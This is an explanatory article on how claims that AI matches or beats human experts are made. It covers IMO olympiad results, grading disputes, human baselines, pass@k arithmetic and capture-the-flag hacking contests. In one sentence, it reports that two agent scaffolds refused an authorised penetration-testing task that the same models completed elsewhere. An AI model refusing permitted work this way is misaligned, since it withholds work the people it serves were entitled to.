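# Measuring AI against human experts in mathematics and cybersecurity

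## What a claim of expert-level or superhuman performance says

People often describe how capable an AI system is by comparing it with human experts, and mathematics and computer security have supplied some of the boldest comparisons. In July 2026 AI models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, earned full marks on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for young mathematicians, as The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, set an AI agent called ARTEMIS to look for weaknesses in a university's live network, where it outperformed nine of ten professional security testers. (An agent, here, is a language model that works through a job by itself, running commands and reading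 what comes back.)

A claim of expert-level or superhuman performance has five parts: a system, a set of tasks, a group of people, the conditions under which each side worked, and a way of scoring the results. Headlines tend to include only the system and the conclusion, even though changing any one of the five parts can reverse the conclusion.

### The five parts of a claim

Language models are usually tested inside a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, retries, checks or helper models, and the scaffold can decide the result. In the network trial, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, two inside the coding tool Codex, and none inside a single-agent scaffold called CyAgent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends testing the whole system with its built-in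 tools, because developers often don't disclose the components and because results for the model alone are little guide to the product in use. The paper concedes that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring answers. Security researchers often build theirs from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), hacking contests in which a competitor proves they solved a task by finding a hidden string, the flag. The results depend a good deal on which tasks are picked, and on luck. In 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the olympiad's six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the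 sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. If one of the five had been as hard as the sixth, the same models would have scored 28 points instead of 35, and might well have won silver.

A perfect score raises a different worry, saturation, which occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates systems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, compared the new full marks with the previous year's 35 out of 42. The gain is real, but seven of the 666 human contestants in 2026 also got full marks, so the best any system could do on this test was tie with them.

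The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same tasks under stated conditions. The choice of group can change the result a lot. Early reports put GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, the test for would-be lawyers, meaning that it beat 90% of the comparison group. A later re-examination, which the newsletter One Useful Thing described, put GPT-4 at the 69th percentile overall and at the 48th percentile of those who passed. The drop from 69 to 48 came entirely from the choice of people. Those who passed go on to practise law, so they are arguably the group that most readers had in mind.

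Test conditions include time, tools, the number of attempts, and anything else that helps one side. When a Google system reached a silver-medal score on the 2024 olympiad problems, it took two to three days to solve four of the six, while contestants have nine hours for all six. Some differences are unavoidable. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm, unlike a person, doesn't tire over many trials.

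The scoring method can change the verdict as much as any other part of a comparison. In mathematics, the easier method is final-answer grading, which marks only the answer, usually by computer. Proof grading marks the whole argument for correctness and completeness, as olympiad judges do. A system can do well on final answers and badly on proofs, because a wrong argument can produce the right number. Some proofs are now written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so no judge has to follow the reasoning. In the network trial, Lin and colleagues gave each finding points for its technical difficulty and the harm it could do, and ARTEMIS came second on total points. If they had ranked everyone by the share of submitted findings that were valid, ARTEMIS's 82% would have beaten one of the ten professionals instead of nine.

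Repeated attempts call for some arithmetic. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A system that solves a task on 30% of attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%, of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. A report could truthfully give either number. The 94% is more useful when a correct attempt can be identified with almost no effort, for example by checking a captured flag in a cybersecurity challenge or a formal proof in Lean. If a mathematician has to read eight proofs to find the correct one, the 30% is a better guide to how useful the system is. The 94% also depends on the attempts being independent, which is a strong assumption. If the 30% is an average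 over a benchmark where the system always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, it will still solve only 30% of the tasks however many attempts it gets.

### Which humans

"Human level" can mean the level of the average contestant, the median working professional, the best individual tested, or a whole group with everyone's successes pooled. Some people also use it loosely for the limit of what any person could do. These levels are far apart. ARTEMIS had nine valid findings. Eight of the ten professionals each had fewer, but the ten together found 49 different flaws. The individual comparison matters more to a firm that can afford one tester, and the pooled total matters more to a firm that invites anyone to report bugs.

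Pooling people's results raises their success rate, just as extra attempts raise a system's. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of solving a task, at least one of them solves it 97% of the time, by the same formula as before. So the fair comparison for a system's best of eight attempts is perhaps the best of eight people, and hardly ever one person's single attempt.

A small change in the comparison can change whether an AI system counts as expert-level or superhuman. In an invented example, a system solves 60 of 100 security tasks. Ten professional testers attempt the same tasks under the same conditions and solve 82, 74, 70, 66, 62, 58, 50, 46, 40 and 32. The four highest scorers specialize in the kind of software the tasks involve, and the other six are generalists.

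| Comparison group | Median number of tasks solved | Verdict on the system's 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The four specialists | 72 | below experts |
| All ten testers | 60 | equal to experts |
| The six generalists | 48 | above experts |

All ten test security for a living, so a press release could accurately use the word "experts" for any row of the table.

Ten professionals is also a small sample. A system at the 70th percentile of a profession would beat at least nine of ten randomly chosen members about 15% of the time (0.7^10 + 10 × 0.7^9 × 0.3), even if everyone performs at their usual level. The network trial recruited its professionals through referrals, professional organisations and calls in security communities, so they weren't a random sample either.

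"Superhuman" is no steadier as a word. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses it, in quotation marks, for scores above average human accuracy. That is a low bar in any field where the average person has no training. At the other extreme stand Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and the paper attempts to fix the vocabulary by percentile:

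| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in the original version) | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | better than 100% of humans |

The scheme rates breadth separately from performance, so Morris and colleagues could call AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, superhuman at its one narrow task while rating the general chatbots of 2023 as only Emerging. This is clearly better than loose talk, but the ratings depend heavily on who counts as "skilled". The percentiles include only adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent. The right comparison group is much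 less obvious for olympiad mathematics, where it could be everyone who got through school algebra, everyone with a mathematics degree, or the few hundred who qualify for the contest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades competing definitions of AGI, gives the scheme only partial credit on this point, on the grounds that the mapping from percentiles to levels needs further specification.

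The upper levels are also very hard to establish by testing. Even if a system beats everyone in a random sample, the sample must include about 300 people to show with 95% confidence that the system is at or above the 99th percentile (0.99^299 is just under 0.05). No sample can establish that a system is "better than 100% of humans". In their follow-up to the scheme, Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest human score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

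Their own baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That makes sense for the general cognitive abilities they want to measure. It would be close to useless for hard mathematics or hacking, since most of the sample would score zero and a system that solved a single problem would rank near the top of the human range.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that claims of "human level" depend on the benchmark and on whichever people were easy to recruit. They want to anchor the scale to the world's population instead. If p is the share of people who would succeed at a task, the task's level is −log_B(p), where B is a base estimated from data. With B = 10, a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3, and a task that one in 100,000 can do is at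 level 5. "Above human level" would then mean the same thing on every test. Nobody has tested the world's population, so they have a language model estimate p from the results and demographics of smaller samples. The best of these estimates had low errors where the researchers could check them against real subgroups, but the data came largely from school assessments and reasoning tests, which are very different from professional security work.

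### Performance and competence

Even a claim with all five parts filled in records only what a system did, and readers usually want to know what it can do. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction for this from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is a system's underlying knowledge, and performance is how the system behaves when prompted to express it. Infants drop their favourite toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands. Allowing for such constraints can also show that a difference is real. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for English, and he still never acquired the syntax.

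Firestone wants the same care in comparisons with machines and suggests three methods: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each side the version of the task that suits it. Zhou and Firestone used the second method to study image-recognition networks that had confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". The networks had to pick from a fixed list of labels, so Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on that list too. People agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict, which made the networks' answers weaker evidence than they had seemed that machines see nothing as people do.

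In the network trial, two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and MAPTA, produced no findings because they refused the task, while the same underlying models worked without refusals inside ARTEMIS. Their zero scores measured performance but are very poor evidence about competence. In general, a low score shows that a system didn't succeed under one arrangement, and someone may soon find a better one.

High scores can mislead too, if the system has found a shortcut that works only on the test. The distinction also applies to people, who may be tired, underpaid or new to the software. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that critics score machines against an inflated idea of human competence, an error it calls "anthropofabulation". For example, a critic might credit a professional with a bug that another week's work would surely have turned up, but credit the machine only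 with what it submitted.

How much competence matters depends on why one is asking. Someone who wants to predict how a system will do on next year's problems needs to know whether it understood the ones it solved, but the owner of a network has little reason to care whether an intruder understood the flaw or stumbled on it.

### The precedent of language understanding

An earlier round of superhuman claims concerned reading and inference. By the early 2020s, specialised language models scored above the human baseline on popular tests of these skills. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten such tasks, the best systems beat people on six, and the human baseline had fallen to eighth on the leaderboard. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU is natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from and concluded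 that the claims were not adequately grounded.

On almost all the SuperGLUE tasks, the systems answered the full test set, while people answered only a sample of it. For several tasks the sample was just 100 items, which for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% on BoolQ, and the five leading systems scored between 90.5% and 92.4%. But a score of 89% on 100 items has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the human sample was too small to establish that any of those systems was better than people.

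Pay was another problem. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, too little to encourage careful work. Some of the answer keys were also wrong or ambiguous. One passage explained that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marked as true the claim that washing your hair with it is bad. A person who reads the passage correctly loses a point, while a model that has picked up statistical quirks in the data may not. Declerck and colleagues cite several models that scored high on inference tests by using such quirks, in some cases without seeing the premise they were supposed to reason from.

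They wrote that without results from a proper set-up, nobody could claim that humans were still better, either. They left mathematics out of the dispute because people clearly outscored the systems there, by 87% to 54.2% on MathQA, a set of mathematical questions in ordinary language.

When AI systems later caught up with humans in mathematics, and then in hacking, the comparison seemed more reliable. Competent readers disagree about whether one sentence implies another, which is partly a matter of opinion, but whether a string is the right flag or Lean accepts a proof can be checked objectively. Two graders can also agree on whether a numerical answer is right, provided the answer key is correct. This fixes much of what was wrong with the scoring of language tests, but it doesn't fix a human baseline based on a few badly paid people answering a fraction of the questions.

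## Mathematics olympiads taken by AI systems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959. Each country may send up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to work alone on three problems, all of which require proofs. Judges mark each solution from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42 points, and give partial credit sparingly. Some problems have a numerical answer, but a contestant who finds it without proving it gets at most one point, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*.

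Roughly half the contestants win a medal. Gold goes to about the top twelfth, silver to the next sixth and bronze to the next quarter. Gold usually requires five complete solutions, though four were enough in three of the ten contests before 2025.

Olympiad contestants are strong competitors. About 300,000 students worldwide enter the yearly competitions through which the United States chooses its team of six, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), a notice from the association that picks the team. Research mathematicians don't take part, so an AI system at "gold-medal level" has matched very gifted teenagers in a timed exam. The typical contestant scores well below that level. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post from the maker of an AI coding tool, gives the median score in 2026 as 16 out of 42, with medians of zero on problems 3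 and 6.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Cline recounts that Google DeepMind's 2024 entry solved four problems and scored 28 points, reaching silver level. It solved one problem within minutes but took days overall. People first translated the problems into Lean for the main system, AlphaProof, so it received them in a different form from the contestants. But AlphaProof also wrote its proofs in Lean, which left little room for argument about whether they were right.

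A year later, Google's and OpenAI's 2025 models worked without the translation, reading the official problems in ordinary language and writing ordinary proofs. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access. Google's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, also kept to the time limit. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought this much more impressive than the 2024 result for those reasons. Both models scored 35 points, with none for the sixth problem.

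The four-and-a-half-hour limit only loosely matches the conditions human contestants face, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* noted that the IMO's organisers couldn't confirm how much computing power either company had used or whether people had intervened.

Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* reported 67 gold-level scores among 630 participants in 2025. According to a blog post that daquisu (2026) quoted on a discussion forum, 46 of those were exactly 35 points, the most common score that year. That leaves 21 contestants, including five with full marks, who did better than Google's and OpenAI's models, which scored 35 and would have tied for 22nd place.

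In 2026, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 matched the best contestants. According to Xiaohongshu's statements, reported in The Standard, the AI companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions within a time limit and without human intervention. Xiaohongshu also said that the IMO's organisers received the solutions for grading. After the contest, the IMO posted news items about the closing ceremony and about two former contestants who had won Fields Medals, and neither headline mentions AI (IMO, 2026). This isn't evidence against the scores, but it means the public has heard mainly from companies that did well and has no list of those that entered and fell short.

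Another contest, the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, has written rules to prevent this. It runs a separate track for AI models, and under its 2026 rules (IOAI, 2026) the organizers themselves publish the ranking, indicate which entries had an output process that the jury verified, and write any comparison with human contestants. A model that the public can't use gets a percentile but no award.

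Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the 2026 IMO problems without going through the IMO. The model's training data stops in May 2026 and the contest took place in July, so the data is very unlikely to include the problems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model had no tools or scaffold and wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems. A language model drafted a marking rubric for each problem, and Anthropic checked the rubrics against public solutions. Three models, one from Google and two from Anthropic, then graded each of the 24 solutions separately. A solution counted as correct only if all three passed it, and all 24 solutions were counted as correct. Human experts graded the first solution in each problem's packet and gave every one 7 out of 7.

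Anthropic specified in advance which solutions the experts would read, so the 42 points are very nearly a single-attempt score rather than a best-of-four score. One of the solutions needed a fresh try at a lower effort setting because the model had run out of space. The 24 passes also suggest that the model is reliable on problems like these. If each solution had an independent chance of less than about 88% of being correct, all 24 would be correct less than 5% of the time. But this inference depends on the judging models' accuracy, since the experts read only a quarter of the solutions.

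Full marks soon became fairly common. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the 2026 problems to four models from American and Chinese companies and reported that each scored the full 42 points. Cheap models did less well. In Cline's test, the small Qwen 3.6 35B model scored 16, the human median, for about 23 cents.

### The dispute over the 2025 grading

The IMO grades through a process called coordination, and the dispute in 2025 was largely about whether AI companies had gone through it. Evan Chen, who graded at both contests, described the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). The coordinators for a problem first try to solve it themselves, then write a marking scheme that fixes what each kind of partial progress is worth. After the exam, the coordinators and the leaders of each country's team read the scripts separately, then meet to settle the marks. Leaders make the best honest case for their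 students, while coordinators try to keep the marking consistent across countries. The schemes are supposed to stay internal, and they can be harsh. Several times in 2025, Chen had to call over the person in charge of the problem to assure a leader that the scheme really was that strict.

A few weeks before the 2025 contest, Joseph Myers warned on a forum for Lean users that comparing AI scores with human ones would cause trouble (Myers and Buzzard, 2025). He assumed that a proper comparison needs the marking schemes used for human scripts. Since those aren't public, he thought AI developers should already have been asking the organisers to have coordinators mark the AI solutions after the contestants'. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena Project, which promotes Lean, replied that he had emailed the organisers.

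Google submitted its solutions to IMO coordinators, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the result "officially graded and certified". OpenAI recruited former IMO medallists to grade its solutions. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reported that people familiar with the process questioned the legitimacy of OpenAI's claim for that reason.

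OpenAI announced its results right after the closing ceremony, while Google waited until the following Monday, according to Willison's blog round-up *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, which quotes both companies. Hassabis said Google had respected the IMO Board's request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had spoken with an IMO board member before sharing its results.

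The angriest account came from a volunteer grader, sragavan99 (2025), who complained in *IMO 2025* that one company had announced its score within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the celebration dinner, employees of another company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark solutions from the company's model on the spot. The grader considered any claim of "officially graded" solutions a misrepresentation at best. Asking a couple of coordinators to look at a proof is very different from sending it through a process that the people in charge of the problems and the marking have endorsed.

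This is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's version. Google's announcement quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, praising the solutions and saying that graders had found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow, which would be odd if the grading had been an informal favour at dinner. But Dolinar was vouching for the proofs and the grader was objecting to the process, so both could be right. Other contests took the episode as a warning. At a July 2025 committee meeting of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), one member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO during a discussion of AI companies competing on site, according to the IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025).

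Both companies published their proofs, so anyone with enough training can check them, which is the best reply to the critics. Epoch AI found that the models had solved the five problems with no logical gaps, although OpenAI's proofs are oddly terse, more like private notes than finished text. A complete proof should get 7 points under any sensible marking scheme. The secrecy of the schemes matters most for incomplete solutions, and none of the five was incomplete.

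This seems to settle whether the proofs were correct, but not whether anyone helped or how many attempts a company discarded, because a finished proof holds no trace of either. The gold cutoff in 2025 was exactly 35 points, so if a strict coordinator had deducted a single point anywhere in the five solutions, OpenAI or Google would have had a silver-level score.

### How much the 2025 result showed

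Epoch AI's argument that people could learn little about AI from the 2025 contest depends on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a grader who also coaches the American team. On Chen's MOHS scale, problems up to about 25 are easy to medium, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal". An IMO usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025, Chen rated five of the six problems at 25 or below and the sixth at 50. Since 2000, when the ratings begin, only one other contest had five problems at 25 or below, and only two other problems had reached 50.

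AI systems could already solve problems of medium difficulty before the contest. AlphaProof had solved a problem with a difficulty rating of 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad. Solving the five problems therefore required no new capability, and the failure on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. A problem rated between 25 and 50 would have been informative, but the contest had none.

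Epoch AI also read the proofs and came to much the same view. Problem 3, the hardest that the models solved, can be solved by trying obvious things, such as putting prime numbers into the condition. On problem 1, the models used paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in one sentence, by noticing that removing a side from a triangle of points leaves another triangle. The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI, because each model had only one submission and no way to check its proofs automatically before submission.

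Chen, who had given the ratings, agreed about the problems, and not only in hindsight. Chen had a full solution to problem 3 by six in the morning, before marking any scripts, and realised then that it was far easier than the jury had expected.

A weakness in the argument is that the ratings measure difficulty for people. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on contests as soon as the problems come out, ran six publicly available models on the same IMO paper. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and chose one by judging them in a knockout tournament. The researchers repeated this four times, and two human judges graded each chosen proof. The table compares the average marks of the two best models with Chen's ratings.

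| Problem | Chen's rating | GPT-5 (out of 7) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (out of 7) | Google's and OpenAI's experimental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The public models' marks did not fall as the difficulty ratings rose, so problems are not hard for machines in the same order as for people. Both models did worse on problem 1, the easiest for people, than on problems 4 and 5, and both scored zero on problem 2, a geometry problem of medium difficulty. The experimental models may therefore have made more of an advance on problems 1 and 2 than those problems' ratings of 5 and 20 suggest.

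Epoch AI mentioned a UCLA professor who reported gold-level performance from Gemini 2.5 Pro using a scaffold and no further training. Balunovic and colleagues got only 13 points from the same model. If a better scaffold can make up that difference, the model already had the ability, and the experimental models mainly made it reliable.

Gaps in difficulty between problems don't affect a full score in 2026, because a system with full marks has solved every problem. The 2026 paper also seems to have been harder for the best contestants, because the gold cutoff dropped from 35 to 29. A student could lose 13 points, nearly two problems' worth, and still win gold. At least half the contestants scored zero on problem 3, and at least half scored zero on problem 6.

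Public models had also improved. GPT-5, the best of the six in 2025, averaged 16 points with each proof selected from 32 candidates. In 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 42 with no selection. The two tests had different graders, and sragavan99 warned that the IMO varies too much from year to year for an exact comparison of AI models over time. But contestants needed fewer points for gold in 2026, so an easier paper can't explain the 26-point gain.

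### Human percentiles on newly released contests

The same project compared models with people on contests that require only a final answer, mainly the AIME (a qualifier for the American olympiad) and HMMT (a university-run tournament). New problems reduce the risk that a model has trained on the answers. Balunovic and colleagues had each model answer every problem four times and reported the average, so that no score depended on one lucky attempt.

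| 2025 contest | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Top 1% of human participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 95.0% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| HMMT | 88.3% | 92.5% | 67.5% | 66.8% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were clearly ahead of the top 1% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest average score of the twelve models listed, was about level with them. People who enter these contests are much better at mathematics than most students. Each contest has only 30 problems, so GPT-5's lead was about three problems on the AIME and more than six on HMMT, where it is harder to attribute to chance.

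GPT-5 beat the top 1% on final answers but fell short of a bronze medal on proofs. It averaged 91% over four final-answer contests and 38% on the IMO, or 16 points, where bronze required 19. Part of the drop is because IMO problems are harder. Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 controls for this difference in difficulty. The two models were within a percentage point of each other on final answers, but Grok 4 averaged only 5 points on the IMO. Many of its first responses were very short, often just an answer with no explanation, which loses nearly every mark at the IMO but doesn't matter in a final-answer contest. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't find a proof, it often cited theorems that don't exist.

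Selecting each answer from 32 proofs raised all of the models' scores. One judge looked through some of the raw proofs and estimated that without selection the scores would probably have been below 10%. Myers's point about marking schemes also matters more here than for Google and OpenAI, because GPT-5 averaged less than full marks on every problem and Balunovic and colleagues had to write their own scheme for partial progress. GPT-5 was only three points short of bronze, and it might have scored somewhat higher or lower under the IMO's scheme.

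### What a contest rank can show

A contest rank fairly measures how a performance compares with those of others who took the same exam, provided the grading was the same. But the IMO's maximum score limits how high an entry can rank. In 2026, full marks beat 659 of the 666 contestants, or 98.9%, just short of the 99th percentile that Morris and colleagues require for their "Exceptional" level.

The contest also covers only short stretches of work. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's 2025 result, estimated that top human solvers need about 10 minutes for an AIME problem and 100 minutes for an IMO problem. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted, pointed out that good research takes months or years, and that long projects pose their own difficulties, such as planning and keeping track of a lot of material. An IMO score is weak evidence of how well an AI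 system can do either.

Among people, success at the olympiad is loosely connected with success in research. Two of the four Fields Medallists of 2026, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, are former IMO gold medallists, as IMO reported. But Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, observed that many top mathematicians didn't do well at such contests, and that many top scorers became competent but not stellar mathematicians. Buzzard doubted in 2025 that solving olympiad problems would translate directly into progress in research.

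Inferring wider mathematical ability from an olympiad score is probably even less reliable for an AI system than for a person. A teenager who wins gold has had only a few years to learn the subject, so the medal also indicates how quickly that person learns, which is useful in any later career. A model may have trained on decades of published olympiad problems and solutions, far more than any contestant could read, so the same 42 points are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on mathematics that nobody has written up.

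## AI agents and people on the same hacking tasks

Capture-the-flag contests avoid most of the marking disputes that followed the 2025 olympiad, because a computer checks each flag as soon as a team submits it. Many are open to anyone, so an AI agent can enter alongside thousands of human teams and be ranked on the same scoreboard. Teams usually choose tasks from a board covering areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

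### Palisade's two contests

In March 2025, Palisade Research, which studies how much damage attackers could do with AI systems, held a 48-hour contest called "AI vs. Humans" with Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises. The contest had 20 tasks, and 403 teams registered. Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that four of the seven AI agents each solved 19 tasks. The best of them, CAI, came 20th.

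The organisers made entry easier for the agents by using only cryptography and reverse-engineering tasks that could be solved without connecting to another machine. They also aimed for a difficulty at which one of Palisade's older agents would solve about half the tasks, and it solved 14. Extra engineering seems to have made little difference. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, while Palisade only gave the coding tool Claude Code a prompt for hacking contests. Claude Code came 21st, also with 19 tasks solved.

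A week later both agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger Hack The Box contest with 62 tasks and 8,129 human teams. CAI solved 20 tasks and came 859th. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five and came 2,496th. About two-thirds of the tasks required a connection to another machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold to handle, so its low rank is weak evidence of how much the underlying model knew about hacking. But CAI's success rate also fell, from 95% of the tasks in the earlier contest to 32% in this one, so either result alone would have given a very misleading picture of the agent.

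### Results in 2026

In April 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in the qualifier for the DEF CON contest, one of the hardest in hacking, and Claude solved none of the tasks. A year later, AI agents were winning easier contests. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes an AI-run entry from the company Veria Labs that solved all 52 tasks at BSidesSF, a San Francisco contest, and came first of 688 teams. The entry ran several models on each task at once, and a coordinating program passed useful discoveries between them.

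Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an account by a security firm whose staff competed, reports that all top ten teams had automated the solving. The tasks were of easy to medium difficulty, but the firm thought some of them would almost certainly have gone unsolved in 2025. Its author came fifth in 2025 playing alone, and estimated that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

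BearcatCTF was a cleaner test of autonomy because three Claude-based agents ran unattended for 24 hours, according to Qiushi in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*. 유 (2026) reported in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that an AI entrant placed 18th in the general division at the final of Codegate, a leading international contest in Seoul. The article credits the winners' success to how they combined several AI models, so the people who beat the AI entrant also had substantial AI help.

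| Contest | AI entry | Tasks solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | CAI | 19 of 20 | 20th of 403 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | CAI | 20 of 62 | 859th of 8,129 |
| Airbnb's invitational, June 2025 | Claude | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |
| BearcatCTF 2026 | Three Claude-based agents | 40 of 44 | 20th of 362 |
| BSidesSF 2026 | Veria Labs | 52 of 52 | 1st of 688 |

AI made slower progress on the hardest contests. In April 2026, Include Security wrote that AI still couldn't solve most tasks at DEF CON or the German contest hxp without human help, although it could apparently solve hxp's cryptography tasks by December 2025.

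### What a rank depends on

Many teams register for a contest and never solve anything, which inflates percentile ranks based on registrations. In AI vs. Humans, only 158 of the 403 registered teams solved at least one task, so CAI's 20th place was in the top 5% of registered teams but the top 13% of teams that solved something. In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI was in the top 11% of registered teams and the top 22% of the 3,994 that solved something. Inactive teams could also affect claims like Tenzai's, reported in SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026), that its system finished ahead of more than 99% of human participants. If half the field was inactive, the top 1% of registrations is only the top 2% of teams that competed.

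When several teams solve every task, speed decides their ranking. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counted 19 human teams that solved all 20 tasks, so a team that missed one could place no higher than 20th. Four agents in Palisade's table missed exactly one task, and they ranked 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd only because of differences in speed. At BSidesSF, 16 teams solved all 52 tasks, and speed again decided the order. Include Security argues that winning on speed takes more agents and faster computers, and therefore more money.

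Agents tend to rank highest early in a contest. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by CAI's developers, reports that the agent was sixth overall when they paused it after three hours. It had dropped 14 places by the end because human teams kept working and finished the challenges. At the Airbnb contest, Claude was in fourth place after an hour, with 13 tasks solved, but it solved only two more in the next two days and fell to 39th.

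Team size also varies widely. The runner-up in AI vs. Humans was a team of two, while many of the top teams had five members. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes a Brazilian team of roughly 73. It isn't obvious how many team members an AI agent should count as, since its owner can run as many copies as the budget allows.

Some human competitors now use AI too. At BSidesSF in 2025, almost half the players in the room had ChatGPT open. In Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour university contest whose organisers gave every participant an AI assistant. Other contests restrict AI. EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts LakeCTF, banned language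 models from the ten-team final in 2026 (EPFL, 2026). A contest with such a ban would make a far better human baseline, but organisers can hardly enforce one online.

NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box ran in November 2025, was the largest attempt to separate teams using AI agents from human-only teams, and it gave both groups the same 36 tasks. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one task. The AI teams solved tasks at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of each group. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

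Hack The Box got the figure of 3.2 by dividing the AI solve rate by the human solve rate for each task and averaging the ratios, an unusual method that gives a lot of weight to tasks that hardly anyone solved. Suppose that AI teams solve an easy task 50% of the time and a hard one 4% of the time, while human teams manage 40% and 1%. The ratios are 1.25 and 4, so their average is about 2.6, even though the average AI team solved only about 1.3 times as many tasks as the average human team. The difference in group size also skews the comparison between the two best teams. The best of 958 teams has an advantage over the best of 120, even if both groups are equally good, because the larger group has eight times as many chances of including an outstanding team.

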